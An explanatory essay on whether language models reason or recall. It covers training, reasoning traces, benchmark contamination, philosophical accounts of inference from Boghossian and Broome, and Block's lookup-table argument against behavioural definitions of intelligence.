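# Reasoning or Recall: What Behavioural Tests of Language Models Can Show, and Whether Only Sound Outputs Matter

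## How a language model answers a question, and why the source of its answers is disputed

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When a user types a question, the continuation is the answer. These answers are now good enough that programmers, lawyers and research mathematicians use them in their work.

A correct answer can be recalled or reasoned out. Most adults remember from school that 7 × 8 is 56, but have to work out that 17 × 24 is 408, perhaps by adding 340 and 68. Recall here means producing an answer, or most of it, from something stored earlier. Reasoning means reaching the answer through intermediate steps that depend on the question and support the conclusion. The answer alone doesn't show which process produced it. Researchers disagree about how far language models do one or the other,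 whether any test can distinguish them, and whether someone who only needs a correct answer has any reason to care.

### From text to prediction

Before a model processes any text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or other symbols. "Manhole" might become "man" and "hole". Given the tokens so far, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, written P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). After "Manhole covers are usually", a model might give "round" a probability of 0.8 and spread the rest over "made", "heavy" and thousands of others. The software picks one token from this distribution, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is the same for a recipe as for a proof, and an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 predictions.

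The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that determine how the program combines its inputs. A large model has billions of them. In pre-training, the parameters start at random values, and the developers run the program over an enormous body of text, the training data, which for current models includes much of the public web. At each position in the text, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues this process on narrower material, such as questions paired with good answers.

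Training scores a model only on how good its predictions are. Parameters that reproduce a widely copied passage word for word would improve the score, and so would parameters that perform addition. A description of the training is therefore not enough to determine how a trained model arrives at a particular answer.

Information stored in a model also behaves differently from a file on a disk. Researchers call what a model can draw from its parameters, without fetching a document, parametric memory. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, which is described in Search Engine Journal's *It Knew Every Word*, reports an experiment that pre-trained small models on biographies of invented people, fine-tuned them on questions about some of those people, and then tested them with questions about the others. A model could become extremely good at predicting the text of a biography and still struggle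 with a question about where the person worked. The experiment shows that a model can be able to recite a text without being able to answer questions from it reliably. The size of this gap may not carry over to commercial systems, because the models were small and the biographies artificial.

### Reasoning traces and reasoning models

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and arithmetic problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. The model then wrote intermediate text before its answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace.

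A trace can help because, as TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* explains, the model takes each written step, together with the original question, as input for the next step. A model that has to answer 17 × 24 at once must produce the first token of the product in a single prediction. If the text already contains "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", it only has to add 340 and 68.

Reasoning models produce such text without being prompted to. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, according to Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* Developers typically train these models by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. The model generates many attempts at a problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final number with a known answer or by running the model's code. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and the training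 software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in those attempts more probable. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check the results easily. Developers call such fields verifiable domains. When the reward depends only on the final answer, it does not directly require the intermediate text to describe the computation accurately, and several researchers doubt that the text does so.

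The name "reasoning model" can mislead, because it refers to how a model is trained and what its output looks like. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 goes a little further and describes these systems as working through problems by generating and comparing several outcomes before selecting an answer. Whether that accurately describes what happens inside them is part of the dispute.

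### The manhole-cover question

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, illustrated the difficulty with a job interview question in a 2023 post for Communications of the ACM. Technology companies used to ask candidates why manhole covers are round. A candidate who had never heard the question had to work out an answer, and might notice that a round cover cannot fall through its own hole, while a square one can if turned on edge and lined up with the diagonal. At first, a good answer may well have shown some ability to analyse. Then the question became famous and was added to the collections that candidates study, so a good answer now most likely shows that the candidate has prepared.

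The words of the answer may be the same in both cases. What has changed is the candidate's history, which the interviewer cannot see.

Kambhampati had a practical reason for raising this. His group had been testing OpenAI's models on planning problems, including Blocks World, in which the task is to find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks into a required arrangement. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of the Blocks World problems, an improvement on earlier models. The improvement could have meant that GPT-4 was better at planning, or that it was better at retrieving something suitable from a larger store of text.

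Kambhampati said that the same difficulty arises with people, and that it grows as people or systems train on larger banks of questions. Teachers face it when they set exams for students who have access to twenty years of past papers. But people's preparation is limited because they have, as he put it, "a life on the side", and few want to spend years on interview questions. An interviewer can also roughly guess what a candidate has read from their age and education. A language model's training has no such limit. It may have included the famous question, hundreds of discussions of it and many variants, and no examiner could read through the training data to find out, even where the developer has published it.

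In AI research, the counterpart of the interview question is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to score and compare models. Researchers usually publish a benchmark so that others can repeat the measurement. The questions then spread over the web, in papers, forums and code repositories, and may end up in the next round of training data. Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar and colleagues, 2025) says that contamination often affects the usual evaluations, which score final answers on established mathematics and coding benchmarks.

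If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for the test items. Otherwise, they have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which the tester hides part of a benchmark question, such as one option in a multiple-choice item, and asks the model to fill the gap. A person who knew the subject but had never seen the test would seldom guess a missing wrong option. Leading commercial models have reconstructed missing options from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, at rates far above chance. This is good evidence that the questions were in their training data, but weaker evidence about how the models answer complete questions, since a student who has seen an exam paper before may still work through the problems.

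Recall is not always a fault. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions contain many items that require only a stored fact or definition. Recall becomes a problem when researchers treat a score as a measure of reasoning even though the models could have achieved it by recall.

A recent experiment resembles the manhole case. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares genuine riddles, which were probably in the training data, with questions that sound like riddles but call for a plain, literal answer. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the look-alikes. One possible explanation is that the models recalled the answers to the genuine riddles. The paper emphasises a tendency to look for an inventive answer whenever a question sounds like a riddle, which is a different fault from reciting a remembered answer. Gemini 3.1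 Pro switched to literal reasoning on the large majority of the look-alikes, while each of the other eight models treated more than a third of them as riddles.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers still disagree about how language models produce their answers, even as the models have improved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a well-known open problem in mathematics. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found by working with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. But OpenAI has already retracted some of the 722 mathematics papers it released in the autumn, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*. In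 the July essay in Quanta Magazine, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said of the unit distance proof that "the model is reasoning like a human would". In the same essay Kambhampati maintained his hypothesis of approximate retrieval, on which a model assembles its answer from stored patterns that resemble the question. *MemoReason* (2026), a September paper, calls it an open question how much of the models' performance comes from abstract reasoning, how much from pattern matching and how much from memorised facts. Two days after the Riemann proof appeared, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied to Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived by asking why there were still no fully self-driving cars, as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports. His objection concerned how general the models' ability is, which is a separate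 question from whether they reason or recall.

People in this debate often run three questions together:

- What process produced the answer?
- Can tests reveal that process?
- Does the process matter if the answer is sound, meaning, roughly, that it is correct and holds up when somebody checks it?

Which process produced an answer is a factual question about the model's computation. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) frames it as a choice between generalisable computation and the retrieval of memorised patterns. A single answer may well involve both, as when a student recalls a theorem and then applies it to a new triangle. The process may also differ between models and between questions.

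Whether tests can reveal the process is a question about evidence, so one could hold that a model definitely either reasoned or recalled and that no examination of its answers will show which. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition (Quanta Magazine, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, 2026). She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, who also cannot explain themselves.

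Whether the process matters depends on what the answer is for. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to qualify it with reasons. Mitchell replied, in effect, that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust the system, including in fields where nobody can easily check the result. Answers are easier to check in mathematics. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that his proof is correct. It runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. The checkers did not need to know how Claude or Alpöge had found those steps. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet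 fully understands the proof.

A view on one of these questions does not commit anyone to a view on the others. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) denies that language models reason in the normal sense of the word, but recommends using them to generate candidate solutions, so long as a separate program or a human expert checks them.

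## What counts as reasoning and what counts as recall

Bubeck says that a model reasons as a human would, and Kambhampati says that models retrieve. They may disagree about what the models do, or they may mean different things by "reason". Computer scientists who test language models tend to define reasoning by the form of the computation, such as whether its steps depend on the question. Philosophers tend to define it by how a thinker relates one thought to another. Both definitions give the same result for easy examples, but they give different results for some ordinary ones, such as long multiplication.

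### Memorisation, comprehension and search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* separates three ways of reaching a correct answer. Memorisation is the capacity to reproduce a sequence of tokens almost exactly as it appeared in training, and it typically survives only small changes of wording. Comprehension, which means much less here than it would to a teacher, is a learned association that survives paraphrase. For example, one test item says that Sammy wanted to go to where the people were and asks where he might go. The link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to pick the right option. Reasoning is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer. The paper finds the same idea in John Locke, who used "reasoning" for what the mind does when it can't compare two ideas directly and has to find others to link them.

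The formal version describes a system that starts from a question x and passes through a series of states:

s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁), …, sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁)

Each state sₜ holds what the system has worked out so far, and each transition fₜ is an operation that produces the next state. The system selects fₜ based on sₜ₋₁. A halting condition H(x, sₜ) equals 1 when the state meets the goal, and the system stops at the first k for which H(x, sₖ) = 1. In Blocks World, the state would be the current arrangement of the blocks, a transition would be a move, and the halting condition would check the arrangement against the target. Which moves are useful depends on the current arrangement, and some problems need many more moves than others. A program that ran the same ten operations in the same order on every question would not be searching, even though it takes many steps.

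The paper argues that a language model cannot, in general, carry out as many steps as a problem needs within a single forward pass, which is one run through the model's layers that produces one token. The number of layers is fixed, so the model performs the same number of operations in sequence however hard the question is. The argument relies on theorems by Merrill and Sabharwal about transformers, the design behind most language models. Under certain assumptions about numerical precision, a forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can handle. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that many step-by-step problems lie outside this class. Writing out a reasoning trace gets round the limit because each new token brings another pass. In an idealised setting, a transformer that writes t tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine,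 the standard mathematical model of a computer. This is one reason the paper recommends that evaluators grade the written steps.

The qualifier "in general" is needed because the theorems concern problems that can grow without limit. Working out 17 × 24 takes only a few steps, and a model with dozens of layers might complete them in one pass, so an immediate answer to a short question could still come from reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* accepts that reasoning can happen internally.

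A system takes only one series of steps each time it answers a question. Saying that the steps depended on the question means that a different question would have led to different steps, or to more of them. The definition therefore describes how a system behaves over a range of questions, so a single answer can't satisfy or fail it.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati distinguishes reasoning from recall differently. In his Communications of the ACM post, he describes principled reasoning as inference or search, often computationally hard, and contrasts it with the "universal approximate retrieval" he attributes to language models. Approximate retrieval is a wider category than memorisation because the stored material need only resemble the question, and it includes much of what *Measuring AI Reasoning* calls comprehension.

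He doesn't dismiss pattern-finding, which mathematicians use all the time, but he holds that a shortcut counts as reasoning only if whoever takes it can prove the hunch from first principles. This is a demanding standard. A chess player who compares several lines of play and then chooses a losing move has surely reasoned, even if badly, yet could not have proved that the move was right.

Kambhampati's account of planning is more helpful. Planning requires knowledge of the available actions, their conditions and effects, standard recipes and past cases. The planner must also assemble this knowledge into a plan that still works when the steps interfere with one another. Outlining a wedding takes mostly knowledge, but a schedule that people will follow also has to ensure that somebody unlocks the kitchen before the caterers arrive. Kambhampati thinks that language models are good at supplying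 the knowledge, and that researchers who claim the models can plan often mistake supplying knowledge for assembling a plan. He adds that a planner who has seen a nearly identical case may have nothing left to assemble.

For this reason he was unimpressed by fine-tuning models on solved planning problems, which he thought only turns planning into retrieval from memory. That conclusion seems hasty, because people also learn to plan from solved examples, and sometimes they learn a method. The dispute is about whether training has given a model a method or a collection of remembered cases.

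*Language and Thought* (2025) objects from the other side that even if a model answers by reproducing a text from its training data, it has to select the right text from an enormous number, which is itself a very hard inference problem. The point is fair, but the inference that selects a text differs from the inference that the text expresses. For example, a librarian may be very good at finding a proof without being able to follow any of it.

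*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) would drop the contrast between reasoning and recall. It argues that reasoning in language models is not meaningfully separate from inference, which here means, roughly, producing outputs from a learned probability model under uncertainty. A language model does this for every output, whether it is reciting a poem or adding two numbers. The proposal may well simplify the vocabulary, but it leaves no words for the difference that Kambhampati and Bubeck are arguing about.

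### What philosophers mean by inference

In philosophy, "inference" has a stricter sense. Suppose you remember that it rained last night, know that rain makes the streets wet, and conclude that they are wet. In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) asks what makes this an inference rather than just one thought following others. It isn't enough for one thought to cause another. A depressive's thought that he is having so much fun may regularly and directly cause him to think how much suffering there is in the world, but he hasn't inferred the second thought from the first.

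Boghossian's answer is the taking condition, which requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. The thinker may be wrong about the support, so bad reasoning still counts as reasoning. Kambhampati's standard would not allow this. The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but no ordinary person could infer it from them in one step, because nobody can see that it follows without going through the long proof.

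What is it to take premises to support a conclusion? The natural suggestion is that the thinker has a further belief, that if the premises are true then the conclusion is true. Lewis Carroll's story *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, from 1895, shows the trouble with this. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a conclusion about a triangle:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
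- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles therefore adds a premise C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C too, but won't accept Z until Achilles adds D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise can make the same demand after every addition, so adding premises never produces the conclusion. A reasoner needs something other than another premise to get from the premises to Z.

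A rule might do this, if the thinker follows it and doesn't merely list it as a premise. Rules would also explain the generality of inference. Boghossian points out that someone who is told that every Malament–Hogarth space-time lacks a Cauchy surface, and that x is such a space-time, can confidently conclude that x lacks one while knowing very little about either term. The inference has the same form as the one about the rain. But following a rule seems to involve grasping what it requires, noticing that it applies and concluding what to do, which is another inference, so the regress may start again.

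John Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, tries to stop it by analysing rule-following as a disposition to act in a certain way and for the act to seem right relative to the rule. Seeming right involves recognising that the answer could be wrong and that it would make sense to check; it isn't a feeling. Someone who gives 125 as the answer to 68 + 57 has something to check, unlike someone who picks 125 as a random number. Broome (2016), in *Responses*, explains how a person following a rule can fall short of their own standard. If you add up a long column of figures several times, you may get different totals, and the right total by your own rule is the one that would come up most often if you kept repeating the sum.

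Broome also gives an example of one belief causing another through memory alone. You see the sun setting behind a tree on a hilltop, and this reminds you that a building once stood there. You haven't reasoned your way to this new belief, because you followed no rule.

Both accounts have been challenged. Philip Pettit, in *Broome on reasoning and rule-following*, denies that Broome has solved Wittgenstein and Kripke's problem of what makes it true that a person is following one rule rather than another that would have given the same answers so far. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) rejects the taking condition as a test every theory must pass. It proposes that a theory should instead explain why it is so odd to draw a conclusion while judging the inference to it to be bad.

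These accounts give very different results when applied to computers. Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, excludes machines outright. He is concerned with inference for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and when a machine goes wrong we blame its designers or users. He acknowledges that this is a stipulation, and we learn nothing from it about how a machine arrives at an answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, require less. They take the core of inference to be a transition between sentence-like representations, guided by a rule built into the system's architecture. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), which considers language models in the light of both views, notes that such a rule applies whatever the subject matter and may be a bad rule. Someone who argues that the streets are wet and therefore it rained is following a rule, though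 a fallacious one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Non-Inferential Transitions*, treat association as a very different kind of transition. The depressive's habit is an association because it depends on what his thoughts are about and would not carry over to other thoughts of the same form.

### Five hard cases

The table applies four of these definitions to the same five cases. Most of the verdicts follow from the definitions, whose authors have not discussed every case.

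| Case | *Measuring AI Reasoning* | Kambhampati | Boghossian | Broome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 from the times table | Memorisation | Retrieval | No inference | Rule-following |
| Long multiplication by a memorised method | Reasoning, if it works for numbers of any length | Reasoning | Inference | Reasoning |
| A student reciting a proof | Memorisation | Retrieval | Inference only if the student follows the argument | Depends on which rule the student follows |
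| A mathematician citing a known lemma | Part of a search | Knowledge used in reasoning | Inference from the lemma | Reasoning from the lemma |
| The ten-thousandth school problem of one type | Possibly comprehension | Retrieval | Inference, now automatic | Reasoning |

Nearly everyone would call 7 × 8 = 56 recall. An adult who knows the table by heart has no premises in mind, and so nothing to take as support. Surprisingly, Broome describes a person who answers 54 as soon as somebody asks for nine sixes as following the rule of multiplication, since they could check the answer, for instance by subtracting 6 from 60. On his account, then, one can follow a rule by remembering. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the account to separate reasoning from recall, but Broome wanted to separate reasoning from mere causation, and the account works well enough for that.

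A pupil doing long multiplication remembers the method, not the product. For two-digit numbers, the method is always four single-digit products and some addition, in a set order. That is close to the fixed series of operations that *Measuring AI Reasoning* does not count as search. For numbers of any length, the pupil has to continue until the digits run out, which requires a halting condition. So a pupil working out 17 × 24 may or may not be reasoning in the paper's sense, even if the written lines are the same, depending on what they could do with longer numbers. Kambhampati can hardly object to a stored method, since the standard planning programs he holds up as real planners also run stored algorithms. The pupil also doesn't need to know why the method works. Boghossian grades human inferences from 1.25, for children, to 2.0, for fully explicit reasoning, and at 1.75 the thinker sees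 that the premises support the conclusion without knowing the principle behind it.

A student can memorise a proof as one learns a song and write out every step of the reasoning, and an examiner who saw only the page would find nothing missing. Broome's idea that an act seems right relative to a particular rule helps to distinguish reciting from reasoning. If the student's rule is to reproduce the textbook, a changed word will seem wrong and a misprint that ruins the logic will seem fine. A student who is following the argument will accept the changed word if the logic survives but object to the misprint, though a good student may be both reciting and following the argument.

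A lemma is an already proved result that a mathematician uses to reach another result. The mathematician may recall it word for word without ever having read its proof. Nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms, but anyone can take it as a premise, relying on Andrew Wiles's proof, and derive something from it. Recall supplies the premise, but the mathematician still has to check that the lemma applies to the problem and work out what follows. All four definitions allow for this use of recall.

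*Measuring AI Reasoning* and Boghossian disagree most about school problems. The paper imagines a model that has seen questions in the style of GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems. After three of them, the fourth may still call for reasoning in several steps. After ten thousand, the next can require only comprehension, which the paper compares to muscle memory. Boghossian would disagree, because on his view an inference that has become automatic is still an inference. Someone who unlocks a phone without thinking still grasps the procedure, and will try to recover it explicitly when the phone doesn't respond.

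Part of the disagreement arises because practice can teach both an association and a procedure. A pupil may have learned to associate "how many are left" with subtraction. But if the problem has 83 apples, of which the children eat 47, and the pupil has never seen those two numbers together, the pupil can't reach 36 by association alone and has to carry out the subtraction.

### Three kinds of recall

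"Recall" can therefore mean at least three things. A stored answer is one the person or model has kept whole, such as 56 or the text of the recited proof. A stored pattern links a kind of question to a kind of response, as "people" leads to "populated areas". A stored procedure is a learned series of operations that the person or model runs on new input. Approximate retrieval, as Kambhampati describes it, relies mainly on stored patterns and on stored answers to similar questions.

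All three can contribute to a single answer. In the problem about the apples, the pupil may choose subtraction because a stored pattern links it to the word "left". The pupil then works through the columns by a stored procedure and recalls 13 − 7 = 6 as a stored answer. Each can also fail separately. If the children have eaten 47 apples and 36 are left, and the question is how many there were at the start, "left" suggests subtraction but the problem calls for addition, so the pupil might subtract correctly and still get the wrong answer.

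Someone who has memorised the procedure for long multiplication can work out that 17 × 24 is 408 without having stored that answer. They compute it from the digits through intermediate results, and other digits would have given another number. This is a simple form of reasoning, because the steps depend on the question and support the conclusion. It is not recall, if recall means producing an answer from something stored instead of computing it.

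Most human reasoning uses stored procedures. Accountants, doctors and logic students routinely apply methods that other people devised and taught them. Critics sometimes object that a language model is only applying what it picked up in training, but if they mean stored procedures, the same objection applies to people. Carroll's story suggests that no reasoner could do otherwise. If Achilles had to reason his way to a justification for each step before taking it, he would never take one, so at some point he has to use a rule he already has. Boghossian now holds that the regress stops with an intuition that the conclusion follows, but the thinker doesn't reason their way to that intuition either. Determining whether language models have stored procedures, or only a great many patterns, requires evidence about their training data and internal computation.

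### Differences of degree and differences of kind

Some of these contrasts have no sharp boundary. Memorisation gradually becomes comprehension as the stored item and the question grow less alike, and the definition of memorisation allows for this by using the words "near" and "small". Procedures vary in the range of inputs they cover, answers in how much of them was stored beforehand, and inferences in how automatic they are. The size of a permissible step also varies. Boghossian makes an exception for the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found obvious many propositions about numbers that the rest of us could reach only through a proof.

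Other contrasts are differences of kind. In a deductive argument, the conclusion either follows from the premises or it doesn't. A procedure with a fixed number of steps differs in kind from one that runs until it finishes, because no fixed number is enough for multiplications of every length. But a large enough fixed procedure could give the same answers for numbers of up to twenty digits. For Boghossian, association and inference also differ in kind, because however direct the link between two thoughts is, the thinker may not take one to support the other.

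When a pupil adds 340 and 68, the total clearly depends on the 340, since writing 350 by mistake would change it from 408 to 418. In a language model, even this kind of dependence can be partial, because the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Changing the 340 in its text might make "408" much less probable, slightly less probable or no less probable at all.

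## The lookup-table argument: the same behaviour from different processes

A pupil who answers 408 to 17 × 24 may have calculated the answer or remembered it. Asking for 18 × 24 would expose a pupil who had memorised only the first product, but not one who had memorised the answer to every question the examiner asked. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case, a machine that could talk sensibly for an hour on any subject by looking up every reply in a list. He argued that such a machine would not be thinking.

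### The view Block attacked

In the Turing Test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, such as an hour. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, but many later writers treated it as a definition of intelligence. By "intelligence" they meant the ability to think or reason, which even a dull person has.

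The test depends too heavily on the judge to work as a definition. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If a user mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A judge could also make the opposite mistake and reject a thinking machine because its style seemed mechanical.

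Block therefore repaired the definition before attacking it. His "neo-Turing Test conception" defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, in words, to any sequence of remarks. He chose "capacity" because behaviourists had faced counterexamples when they defined mental states as dispositions to behave. A paralysed person can be in pain without being disposed to show it, and a good actor can show pain without feeling any. But a paralysed person still has the capacity to answer sensibly, even if they can't exercise it, and so does a clever person playing dumb. It is also hard to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligence without being intelligent.

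Block's view, which he called psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. Two systems could respond identically to everything anyone said or might have said to them, while one was fully intelligent and the other was not intelligent at all.

### An hour of conversation on tape

Block begins with all the strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has finitely many words and a person can type only so many in an hour. Some of the strings read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. Block calls these "sensible strings", and a large, clever, well-funded team could in principle list them all. To make the replies convincing, the team might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

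The team records the list on tape, and the machine uses it as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random and types its fourth sentence.

The same search produces every later reply until the hour is up. The tape contains sensible replies even if the judge types nonsense. In a version that needs less storage, the team stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point.

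The argument against the neo-Turing Test conception is short:

1. If the conception is true, anything that can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says to it is intelligent.
2. It is logically possible for a machine to do this by looking up all its replies in a stored list.
3. Such a machine is not intelligent.
4. Therefore the conception is false.

Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it types a clever pun, the pun shows the intelligence of the programmer who thought of it and put it on the tape. But he thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, just as children do, however much their parents contributed.

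The argument for psychologism also requires that an intelligent person could give the same responses as the machine. The difference between them must then lie in how they produce those responses. Block admits he hasn't quite shown that his machine could duplicate a real person's responses. He suggests the programmers could come closer by using a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

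### Jones and the Martians

A critic might object that Block has given "intelligence" a new meaning, since we usually judge people's intelligence by what they say and do. Block replies with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones lets the first grandmaster open, opens with the same move against the second, copies the second's reply in his game with the first, and so on. In effect, the grandmasters are playing each other. Anyone who learns this will stop treating the games as evidence that Jones is intelligent, without changing what they mean by "intelligent".

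Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) compares Jones to an impostor in computer security who forwards each security challenge to the person he is impersonating and sends back that person's response. Neither Jones nor the impostor needs to store answers, so an examiner could not catch them by limiting their memory and would have to cut them off from their helpers.

In a footnote, Block says that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is of the most elementary kind, not because it echoes other people, as Jones may suggest. The machine would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo.

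Block also considers the charge that psychologism is chauvinistic. Suppose we met Martians who behaved just as we do, contributed to our journals and made films we enjoyed, and psychologists then discovered that their minds worked by very different mechanisms. Block agrees that it would be crude to conclude that they weren't intelligent. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, but it doesn't require every intelligent being to use the same one. He can't say exactly what his machine lacks, except a "richness" of processing that may have something to do with general principles of learning and problem solving. He thinks he doesn't need to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive without having a better one.

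That is enough to refute a definition, but it helps little in judging a language model. A model may work very differently from a human brain and still be intelligent, as the Martians are. Without an account of richness, we can't use the argument to determine how much processing would be enough.

Another objection is that the machine can pass only tests of limited length. Block answers that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a Turing Test lasting five hundred years. A critic could reply that people could continue indefinitely if not for death, boredom and finite memory. But to explain that idealisation, the critic has to distinguish the mechanisms that process language from those that cause boredom, and so has to talk about what happens inside a person.

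### Whose words, and whose thinking?

Hanoch Ben-Yami, a philosopher who replied to Block in 2005, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but thinks the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour. He compares the machine to a man who woos a woman by reciting romantic poetry that somebody else whispers to him. The machine likewise gives only the answers its programmers chose in advance.

If Ben-Yami is right, a behaviourist can accept Block's verdict on the machine without accepting psychologism, because reciting someone else's words would be a different kind of behaviour from speaking for oneself. But an examiner who has only a transcript of a system's inputs and outputs still couldn't tell the two apart. The woman hears the same poetry in either case, and she would have to find the whisperer to learn whose it is.

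The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine is unintelligent at all. He sets three ground rules for discussing it:

- The table must be exhaustive and must not rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks.
- Nobody may create the table by having thinking beings act out all the possible conversations.
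- The discussion must leave open the possibility of a computational model of the human mind that accounts for everything except conscious experience.

To justify the ban on actors, McDermott imagines a crowd of them recording Aunt Bertha's reply to every possible next remark, so that a computer can play back the one that fits. The judge is then really talking to the actors, after a delay. The delay grows if they work two or three remarks ahead. McDermott says that even when they have recorded the whole hour in advance, there has been no point at which the judge stopped talking to them. Block could answer with a comparison he had already made between his machine and a two-way radio. The person at the other end of a radio hears the questions, but nothing the judge types reaches the programmers. Block could draw the line at the last stage of McDermott's sequence, because the judge's words guide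 the actors at every stage until then, when they have already recorded everything.

McDermott's main argument starts from the third rule. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's psychology well enough to converse as she would. In an hour it can pass through only finitely many states, so an automatic process could work out in advance, without actors, what the program would do after every possible input, and write the results out as a tree. McDermott regards this tree as an optimised version of the program, and argues that if we attribute beliefs and intentions to the program, we should attribute them to the tree too. At the least, nobody can dismiss out of hand the idea that the tree is intelligent.

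A smaller example suggests why this might not follow. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. A programmer could run a multiplication program on all of them, store the products and delete the program. The table would give the same answers as the program, but looking up 17 × 24 would not involve adding 340 and 68 to get 408. If reasoning means going through steps that depend on the question, looking up the answer is recall, even though a computation originally produced it. McDermott could reply that the table and the lookup together amount to the original program in another form. The disagreement would then be about whether thinking requires the steps to take place when somebody asks.

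### Counting the entries

Block knew that his machine would be enormous. He took an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for the hour. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly from a list of 10,000 common words, and estimates about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. For fifty exchanges he puts the tree at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes. (Multiplying out his own figures gives nearer 10¹⁸³⁵⁰, but the difference hardly matters.)

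Block needed only a logically possible counterexample, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He shows that behaviour never logically entails a process, because for any finite set of questions there could be a table that gives the same answers as a reasoner. But an examiner is testing a machine that somebody has built, so it also matters whether such a table could be built in practice.

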